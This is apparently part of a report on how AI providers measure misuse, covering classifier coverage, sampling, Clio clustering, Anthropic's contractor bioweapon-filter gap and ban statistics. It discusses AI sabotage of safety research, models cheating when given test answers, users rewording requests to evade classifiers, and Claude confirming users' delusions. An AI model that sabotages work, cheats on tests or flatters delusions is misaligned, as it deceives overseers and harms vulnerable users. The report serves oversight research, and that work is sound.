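A harmful use has to get through several steps before a reviewer recognises it, so coverage is a product:

coverage = visible share × sensitivity × share of flags read × reviewer accuracy

*Reviewer accuracy* is the share of harmful uses that reviewers recognise among those they open. Each factor applies to the harmful uses left after the previous step, so the visible share is the share of harmful use, not of all use, that staff may read. In the invented month, staff could see everything and never misjudged what they read, so coverage was 1 × 0.9 × 500/10,090 × 1, or 4.5%.

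The table uses other invented values to show how coverage changes when a provider improves one step at a time.

| Invented case | Visible share | Sensitivity | Flags read | Reviewer accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 90% | 5% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Perfect classifier | 60% | 100% | 5% | 80% | 2.4% |
| No exempt customers | 100% | 90% | 5% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Staff read every flag | 60% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 43.2% |
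| Staff read every flag, but the harm is new to the classifier | 60% | 10% | 100% | 80% | 4.8% |

Because staff at the starting point read one flag in twenty, coverage cannot rise above 5% even if the provider changes its contracts or improves its classifiers. Hiring enough people to read every flag raises coverage twentyfold, and the visible share then becomes the tightest limit. In the last row, the provider employs all those reviewers, but they find very little of the new kind of harm because the classifier rarely flags it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured a drop of this kind. An AI auditor detected 81.5% of unsafe agent runs on its own, 37% behind an untuned filter, and 72.8% after the researchers tuned the filter.

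This calculation leaves out harm that staff learn about through complaints and outside leads. Those sources add to the total harm found, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how often victims complain.

Reviewer accuracy of 80% may be too high an assumption, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In the invented month, 0.9% of flags are harmful, which is close to the 1% in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of them, they would recognise about three harmful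 conversations instead of 4.5. Reading text is a different task from scanning images, so the exact figure may not apply.

Some material is also hard to judge, even for an alert reader. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors spent 90 minutes on each long record of an AI system's research work, trying to tell whether the system had sabotaged the project. At one cut-off, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly suspected 31% of the honest work. If 1% of real records contained sabotage, about 1.6% of their accusations would be right. A plain request for a poison recipe is much easier to judge, but customers increasingly run agents that take hundreds of steps, and reviewing those is closer to the auditors' task.

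### Estimating the misses

To use the coverage formula, a provider needs to know its classifier's sensitivity, which staff can't learn from flags alone. A victim's complaint may expose one missed case without showing how many others there were. The provider has to estimate sensitivity by reading a sample of unflagged traffic or planting test cases whose answers it already knows.

In the invented month, the classifier misses 10 harmful conversations among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, or about one in a million. Staff would have to read about 3 million of the unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of coming across at least one harmful one.

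A smaller sample can badly mislead staff about how much the classifier misses. Suppose they read every flag, confirm the 90 harmful conversations, then read 10,000 random unflagged ones and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, the unflagged traffic could still contain up to 3,000 harmful conversations, so the classifier's sensitivity could be anything from 3% to 100%. Staff would also have opened 10,000 conversations that nobody had reason to suspect, which Microsoft's rules, for one, do not allow.

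Planting violations takes much less reading than finding genuine ones. Staff write harmful conversations, send them through a test account so that they look like ordinary traffic, and count how many the classifier flags and how many the reviewers then recognise. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 known violations are enough to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. To collect 100 genuine violations at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, staff would have to read about 10 million conversations.

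A planted case can test the whole review process, including the human reviewers, if they don't know which cases are fake. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal for AI laboratories, "oversight red-teaming", in which a developer directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its ordinary monitoring detects the sabotage.

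Planted cases tend to be too easy to detect. Mohl and colleagues made artificial violations by giving AI models the answers to the tests they were taking. The models often ignored the answers and tried to solve the tests honestly, sometimes failing, so the record contained little to find. When the researchers told the models to reveal that they had the answers, the checking software flagged nearly every case, but real cheaters rarely reveal what they are doing. A provider that writes its own test attacks will probably base them on harms its classifier already knows. The test will then overestimate the classifier's sensitivity to familiar harms and provide almost no evidence about its sensitivity to new ones.

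Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence from medicine is discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the cases under review did not raise sensitivity above that of two independent readers.

### Requests, accounts and customers

Staff also have to decide what to draw at random. Someone might send 50 requests, each for a slightly different letter from a bank. Each request looks like ordinary office work, but together they are a fraud campaign. If staff read a random 1% of all requests, they have a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50, a 31% chance of seeing exactly one, and about a 9% chance of seeing two or more. If a reviewer needs to see five letters before the pattern becomes obvious, the chance of seeing enough is about 1 in 7,000.

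For the same amount of reading, on average, staff could pick 1% of accounts and read everything in them, which would give them a 1% chance of seeing the whole campaign. That is still poor, but about 70 times better than 1 in 7,000. When a single request is enough to show misuse, reading scattered requests works far better, because staff have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. A provider worried about both kinds of misuse needs to sample both whole accounts and scattered requests.

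Staff can also sample customers, the businesses that buy access. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 20 of them break its rules, and staff review 200 chosen at random. The sample has about a 33% chance of including at least one violator. For a 95% chance, staff would have to review about 1,400 customers.

These figures assume that reviewing a customer is enough to expose the violation, which is doubtful when a customer sends millions of requests. Vets face the same problem with large herds and sample in two stages, first choosing herds and then animals within them. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that inspectors should test 9 animals in each of 62 herds if 5% of herds are infected and 30% of the animals in an infected herd carry the virus. Nine animals are enough only because infection is so common within an infected herd. If one malicious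 visitor sent 1 in 1,000 of the hardware chain's requests, staff would have to read about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one of that visitor's. Reviewing 200 customers this way would mean reading about 600,000 requests.

The end user is often a better unit to sample than the request or the customer. If a business passes on safety identifiers for its end users, the provider can pick some of those users at random and read each one's requests together, without reading the rest of the traffic.

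Reading many requests from the same account also makes estimates of prevalence less precise, since those requests tend to resemble one another. Stevenson gives a formula for the loss, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items read per group, and ρ runs from 0, when items in a group are no more alike than items from different groups, to 1, when they are identical. If staff read 50 requests from each of 200 accounts and ρ is 0.2, then D is 10.8, and the 10,000 readings give about as much information as 930 independent ones. Stevenson uses 0.2 in an example about cook stoves in villages. The value for AI traffic could be higher or lower, and would differ between types of harm.

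### Sampling by risk

Staff are more likely to find problems if they look more often where they expect them. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* gives an example from deer, in which one group has five times the disease risk of the other. Inspectors need 17 samples to reach a given chance of detection if they take 80% of them from the riskier group, but 50 if they take only 10% from it.

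Choosing by risk can also save substantial work when reviewers sample whole customers. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) calculated that Swiss inspectors who sampled 1,241 farms chosen by risk would have a 99% chance of detecting one cattle disease if it was present on 0.2% of farms. That is the same rate as 20 violators among 10,000 customers. For simple random sampling from a large population, the formula gives about 2,300 farms. The risk factors came from published studies and expert opinion, so the saving depends on the experts being right. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 had not anticipated promotions for dubious medical products, which suggests that AI misuse is harder for experts to predict.

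A sample that favours risky content misrepresents the whole, but staff can correct for this if they know each item's chance of selection. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample images using weights based on how many people saw each image and a model's estimate of its risk. To estimate prevalence, their system divides each result by the image's chance of being drawn, so an image with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. For the same number of images checked, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

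If an AI provider could match the best of these gains, it would need to read about 27,000 conversations instead of 300,000 to find a harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000. That is still a lot, but a company could do it. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling and people check part of it.

For the method to work, every item must have some chance of selection, even those the risk model rates as perfectly safe. Otherwise the sample will miss the same kinds of harm the model misses. The weighting must also stay moderate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, ordinary weighting narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but very heavy weighting made it almost three times as wide again. With such heavy weighting, a single harmful item that the model rated as safe counts for so much that it can swing the estimate.

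Concentrating too heavily on the obvious suspects can also make a search less efficient. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press considered airport screening in which officers pick travellers at random and keep no record of whom they have already checked. If traveller i is the offender with probability p_i and the officers pick that person with probability q_i at each check, the average number of checks needed to find the offender is the sum of p_i/q_i over all N travellers. This average is N whether officers choose everyone with equal probability or in strict proportion to risk, because in the second case they keep rechecking the same innocent high-risk people. The average is lowest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. Under this rule, a traveller with nine times the usual risk should be screened three times as often, an example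 given in Scientific American's *Face Value*.

Suppose one of 10,000 customers is a violator, and 1,000 of them are each nine times as likely as the rest to be the one. Equal or proportional sampling takes 10,000 checks on average to find the violator, and the square-root rule takes 8,000. A provider that keeps records can check each customer only once, starting with the risky group, which takes about 3,000 checks on average. Press's result therefore matters less for a queue of flags, where staff close each case after reading it, than for repeated checks on customers whose behaviour may change between checks.

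Press also considered offenders whom the officers may fail to recognise. The best sampling rate is then proportional to the square root of the ratio of risk to the chance of recognition. If two groups of customers are equally risky, staff should check the one whose violations are harder to spot more often. Review queues tend to do the opposite, because classifiers send reviewers the cases that are easiest to detect.

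### How far the arithmetic holds

All these calculations assume a prevalence that nobody knows beforehand. If a provider reads 300,000 conversations because it expects 1 in 100,000 to be harmful, but the true figure is 1 in a million, it has a 26% chance of finding even one. The provider also has to decide what counts as harmful, and reviewers may disagree about cases such as the question on fumes.

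The simple formulas assume that conversations are independent, as Mohl and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. But misuse comes in bursts, such as when one person tries fifty wordings of a request or a jailbreak spreads through a forum. A sample from one week may contain no misuse, and a sample from the next may contain several cases from the same person. The 3/n bound is therefore less certain than it looks, and a clean sample from one month is weak evidence about the next.

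People who want to misuse a model also adapt to the review. Someone whose request triggers a warning can reword it until the warnings stop, so a classifier's sensitivity is likely to be lowest for the most determined users. A classifier that catches 90% of test cases might catch 20% of theirs, and the provider would see only a drop in flags, which would look like an improvement. Random sampling is harder to evade because rewording a request does not change its chance of being picked. An offender can still split the work between accounts or move it to a service where staff cannot read it.

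For common problems, though, random sampling works well. If 5% of a shopping assistant's answers break a rule, a competent reviewer who reads 59 random answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Mohl and colleagues suggest that about 200 are enough to estimate a rate of up to 10% within five percentage points, and one person could read that many in a day or two. A provider could use such samples to learn whether a new model gives careless medical advice or whether a policy change has made its classifier too strict. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends taking extra samples from small but important groups, such as conversations about mental health crises, so that a modest sample covers them too.

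Sampling may also deter misuse. If staff review a new random 2% of customers every month, a business that constantly breaks the rules has about a 22% chance of being selected within a year and 52% within three years. Its chance of losing access is smaller, but a company that has built its product on the model may still want to avoid that risk. The risk would not deter a fraudster who uses a stolen key and expects to abandon it within days.

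The evidence for deterrence is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make AI researchers more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly, but those people were not trying to evade detection. A provider could test the effect on its own customers by announcing random reviews to half of them and comparing violations between the two halves, counting violations the same way in both.

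## What studies of real traffic have measured

Reading 300,000 conversations would take more than five people a year. A language model can do it quickly and cheaply, and no employee has to see what anyone wrote. Anthropic introduced such a system, Clio, in December 2024. The company has since used models to examine samples of up to 1.5 million conversations for research, and in 2026 it used one to search a much larger body of traffic for signs of work on biological weapons.

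### From conversations to clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations by topic. Suppose somebody asks Claude, in Anthropic's consumer app, which cleaning products give off dangerous fumes. A model first records attributes of the conversation, such as its language and a short summary of what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details. The system then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters, so the question about fumes might join others about household chemicals. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and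 work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. A person who spent two minutes on each would need about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. A model then checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters and removes any that still contain private information, including details that could identify a small business or village. When Anthropic tested these protections on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the clusters that analysts would see.

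Discarding small clusters also hides rare misuse. With a cut-off of 50, a kind of misuse would have to occur at least 50 times in a sample of a million conversations, or 1 in 20,000, to appear as its own cluster. If it occurred in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the sample would contain about ten examples, which Clio would either discard or mix into a larger cluster about something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

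For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read the conversations themselves. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a spam network and removed them.

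Staff also used Clio when they did not know what to look for. They ran it after Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, and before that year's American elections. Anthropic's rules prohibit campaigning, and most of the election activity staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing promotional material. Anthropic did not ban users automatically based on Clio's results, because Clio could easily put an innocent user in a suspicious cluster.

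### Checking the summaries, and the classifiers

Staff had to read 200 conversations to check the summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. When a conversation included harmful requests, the model tended to include those in the summary and leave out the others, which is a less serious error for a safety team than missing the harmful ones.

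Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole process on invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio correctly sorted 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations into 20 categories, and 84% of 19,488 concerning ones into 18. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with harmful material, which also lowered the quality of some of the invented conversations. Each topic came up about a thousand times, so the tests don't show whether Clio would detect ten unusual conversations in a million.

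The comparison with Anthropic's existing classifiers is more useful for abuse monitoring. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. On the 200 conversations that staff had read, Claude's scores and theirs gave much the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.84. Agreement is probably lower on ordinary traffic, because half of the conversations in this set were flagged, which made many of them easy to tell apart.

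For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Where the two disagreed, one was probably wrong. For example, the classifiers had flagged many harmless requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

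In other clusters, the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. Figures on classifier sensitivity in real traffic are rare, and these are rough, since some conversations in those clusters may have been acceptable and the comparison left out Anthropic's other classifiers. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that no classifier flagged.

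The method treats Claude's concern score as correct. If Claude gives a low score to a cluster involving a new kind of harm, and the classifiers rarely flag it, the comparison will show no problem. Clio is therefore better at finding inconsistent enforcement of familiar rules than at finding harms that none of Anthropic's systems detect.

### How often Claude confirms a delusion

Anthropic has since used Clio to study harm to users as well as misuse by them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. They call the first risk "reality distortion potential". In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.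 In one cluster of conversations, people presented technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations that had almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, since the researchers did not want Claude to empower those users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 1 in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

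In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. Chance could move a count of that size by only about 6% either way, so a bigger sample would add little. Mistakes by the two models matter much more. In a test, the screening model missed slightly more than 10% of conversations with a moderate or severe problem. If it misses severe cases at the same rate, the true figure is closer to 1 in 1,200 conversations than the measured 1 in 1,300.

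The rating model's mistakes could instead make the estimate too high. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement by that standard. The study's clusters include 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so moderate cases seem to outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If the model rated just 5% of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than a quarter of the severe total. It seems safest to treat 1 in 1,300 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

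Even so, staff could hardly have obtained the figure by reading conversations themselves. They would have had to read about 4,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe case, and many times more to compare one kind of conversation with another. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe problems of at least one of the three kinds in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

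They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message later may never come back to tell Claude.

In a separate analysis of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. A provider that waits for complaints would therefore miss many of these cases, since the person at risk is often pleased with the answer. The share of rated conversations with this potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, though a change in who leaves ratings could explain part of the rise.

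### Coding sessions that are too long to check

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies similar methods to about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and recorded the type of work, who made the decisions, and whether the user succeeded. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

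The study measures productive work, not misuse, but it bears on oversight because Anthropic had trouble checking whether the model's labels were right. In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts, and Claude responds to each with an average of 2,400 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need nearly 40 minutes to read Claude's side of one session, and could read about 12 sessions in a working day. Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as the correct answers.

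Anthropic therefore checked the labels in other ways. It used telemetry, the records that the software makes automatically, such as whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. Telemetry showed such changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. Anthropic also compared the labels with those of a strong reference model, which agreed on "the majority of sessions". Telemetry can confirm that code changed, but not that the code was for breaking into somebody's network. A provider that uses a model to look for malicious sessions would therefore have to check its labels with a second model, planted cases, or reviewers with a great deal of time.

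### Business traffic is mostly missing

These studies cover little business use, which is the subject of most of a provider's contracts and exemptions. The published Clio results exclude Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and all API customers. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its direct API traffic for safety investigations, excluding accounts such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention, but Tamkin and colleagues published none of those results. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations.

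The Claude Code study leaves out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person prompting it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. The main text defines the sample by how people reached Claude Code (a command line, the Claude.ai site or a desktop app), not by account type, so it is unclear how many sessions were for business customers.

The main exception is Anthropic's agent study, which sampled individual tool calls from the public API. Its sample gives a rough idea of how many actions are risky, but not of how many customers have a deployment that breaks the rules.

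Figures from consumer traffic are a poor substitute for measurements of business traffic. The rate in Sharma and colleagues' study varies so much by topic that a companionship app might confirm users' delusions far more often than Claude.ai does, while a bank's invoice-sorting system built on the same API might almost never do so. A provider would have to know what its customers' end users talk about to apply the figure of 1 in 1,300 to business traffic.

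### Eleven months without flags

The largest search of this kind covered contractors, not consumers or customers. Anthropic hires them through outside vendors to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses the results in training. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that it had not applied one of its most important safeguards to these conversations.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so suspicious messages never reached a reviewer.

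The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the individuals and small groups the safeguards mainly target. Most of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the protections. At the time, 50,000 contractors had exemptions even though nobody at Anthropic had vetted them. The August report changes the February rating to "low" and acknowledges that the earlier assessment had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

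Because there were no flags to look up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get dangerous answers out of a model so that its developer can fix the weakness. The Next Web reported the following breakdown.

| Source of the transcripts | Marked as high risk | Read by staff |
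|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None mentioned |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, but a handful of the conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

### What 92 readings can rule out

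Random readings of 30 of the 378 red-teaming exercises found no misuse. At 95% confidence, the misuse rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, or about 36 of the 378, though the readings give no evidence that there was any.

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read only 8% of the 378 flagged transcripts from the group where such a person would most likely have hidden. Even at 15 minutes each, a few people could have read them all in a few days at most. That might still not have revealed a threat actor, because red-teamers are employed to ask for dangerous information and a real attempt would have looked like ordinary red-teaming.

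Staff read all 62 transcripts in the other group, so it has no sampling error. The uncertainty is in how many transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to mark. If it marked 90% of those that deserved a reading, staff missed about 7, and if it marked half, they missed 62. The published accounts of the review don't give a measured sensitivity for this search or mention a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 classified as safe.

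A small sample of those transcripts would not have helped much, because misuse was probably very rare among them. About a hundred planted cases of misuse, some open and some disguised, would have been more informative.

Anthropic had a partial check of this kind in another large search, of internal testing records for times when Claude had reached the internet by mistake. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. In the contractor review, Anthropic had no known case of misuse to test the search against.

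### Why Anthropic thinks harm was very unlikely

Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that a model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated use over weeks.

If that is right, it also makes the search more reliable. A contractor who needed 20 conversations to make progress would have given Sonnet 5 twenty chances to detect the problem. Even if the model caught only half of such conversations, the chance of its missing all 20 would be about one in a million, assuming each miss is independent. But a person who had learned to phrase questions as routine laboratory work would probably avoid detection in every conversation for the same reason. If disguise cut the chance of detection to 10%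 per conversation, the model would miss all 20 about 12% of the time.

The shortness of the conversations is weaker evidence than it appears, because many contractors could have returned to the same subject day after day in separate conversations. The 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges over the eleven months, an average of about 2,700 each. The published accounts don't mention whether Anthropic combined each contractor's transcripts before the model assessed them.

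In his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the premise about sustained use. He argues that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a substantial difference. The review is more reassuring if an attacker needs weeks of help, because a moderately sensitive search would then probably expose anyone who was not disguising the work, whereas if one good answer is enough, the review could fail by missing a single transcript.

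The review is fairly good evidence that contractors were not openly and repeatedly asking for help with biological weapons. It is much weaker evidence that no single careful person was seeking such help, particularly someone with a red-teaming job. Few people would attempt this, and that probably supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the 92 readings do.

### Gaps that nobody is looking for

Anthropic writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its safeguards generally. thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about. A classifier's measured sensitivity doesn't apply to traffic that never passes through it, and when flags on one platform fall to zero, that can look like good behaviour.

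In the coverage formula, the visible share of the contractors' conversations would have been close to 100%, since Anthropic had kept the text and its staff could read it. But no classifier was working to flag conversations, so flag-triggered review had a coverage of zero. A small random sample from every source of traffic could have revealed the problem within weeks. Reviewers would only have had to notice that red-teamers' questions about pathogens were getting answers when the classifiers should have blocked them, even if the sample contained no weapons request.

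Anthropic's routine monitoring of its internal traffic covers much less than the search it ran afterwards. ai.rud.is lists sampling rates that range from every completion in one category of agent use down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. Software filters out false alarms, and about 50 records a week go to researchers for manual review. Staff can use a model to search everything for a particular danger once somebody has decided to look, but day-to-day monitoring has to cover many dangers at once.

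Anthropic could carry out the contractor review only because it still had the transcripts. It normally deletes ordinary API customers' unflagged conversations within 30 days. If the same setting had switched off classifiers and flag logging for a group of business customers, investigators who discovered the mistake after eleven months would have had about one month of text to search, and none from customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

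## What enforcement totals and threat reports show

Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations once, after discovering a mistake, but it enforces its rules against ordinary accounts every day and publishes totals every half-year. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It banned far fewer accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

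| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. The total number of bans is therefore not a count of harmful uses, and it doesn't separate bans by reason or businesses from consumers.

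One offender can also account for many bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on its investigations, describes a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. It also describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that carried requests from Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer. Anthropic asks some suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail to, so a person who ignores the request may count the same as a fraudster in the ban total.

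Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the two half-years. The company doesn't explain its figures, and the rise could reflect more users, better detection or a campaign against resellers as easily as more misuse.

A ban for a minor-sounding reason can involve something serious. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers for being in countries it doesn't serve. They had used Claude in work on toxins with both medical and harmful uses.

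### Why the appeal figures give no error rate

About 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The share of all bans that were mistaken is probably lower, because people banned by mistake have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts.

Overturned bans make up 0.4% of all bans, but this would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned person appealed and won. Many people who lose a free account will open another or switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

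Very different error rates could lead to about the same number of overturned bans, as two invented cases show. If 3% of the bans were mistakes, 342,000 accounts wrongly lost access. If 15% of their owners appealed and Anthropic recognised the mistake four times in five, it would overturn about 41,000 bans. It would overturn about as many if only 0.5% of the bans, or 57,000, were mistakes, but 80% of those owners appealed and nearly all of them won.

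The success rate of appeals tripled between the two half-years. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have judged appeals more generously. Some appeals decided in one half-year probably concern bans from the previous half-year, which makes the comparison even less precise.

Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are mistaken by having staff re-examine 1,000 of them chosen at random. If about 10% were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within two percentage points. The sample would not include harmful accounts that Anthropic never banned, so estimating their number requires the separate methods for missed cases.

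The totals give some idea of how much staff can have read. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Spending two minutes on each would have taken about 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. It seems likely that software made most of these decisions, or that staff banned linked accounts in large batches. Users filed about 2,200 appeals a day, which nine people could handle at the same speed. For many banned users, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at their case.

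### Child-safety reports

Both companies also publish how many reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the same period, covering 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI has a worse problem or a better detection system.

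OpenAI has far more users. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the European Union in the six months to September 2026. Anthropic puts its European audience "well below" 45 million for a period that ended in October 2025. The products also differ. OpenAI's Sora could turn an uploaded picture into a video, whereas Claude does not generate images. A fair comparison of the rates would require knowing how many people upload pictures to each service.

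The totals also depend on how thoroughly each company searches. Anthropic found 12,614 of its cases by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A classifier for previously unknown images found 2,018, and 193 reports concerned other dangers, such as grooming or trafficking. Anthropic does not explain why these categories add up to 254 fewer than the total.

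At least 84% of Anthropic's reports therefore came from matches with images that somebody had already identified. A larger database of fingerprints would produce more matches even if users' behaviour stayed the same. The figures are good evidence that automated detection of known images works at scale, but most misuse of a language model involves text, and no such database exists for text.

Anthropic runs its hash matching only on its own services, so its total presumably leaves out any images that AWS reports from Bedrock. Anthropic also switched from counting reports to counting pieces of content. Its total of 5,005 for the second half of 2025 uses the new unit, so the two half-year totals do not show a threefold rise.

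### What European transparency reports cover

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the standard template requires companies to state how many moderators they employ, what proportion of decisions they automate fully or partly, and how accurate the automated tools are. These figures are missing from Anthropic's ban totals, but the DSA reports that include them leave out most business use.

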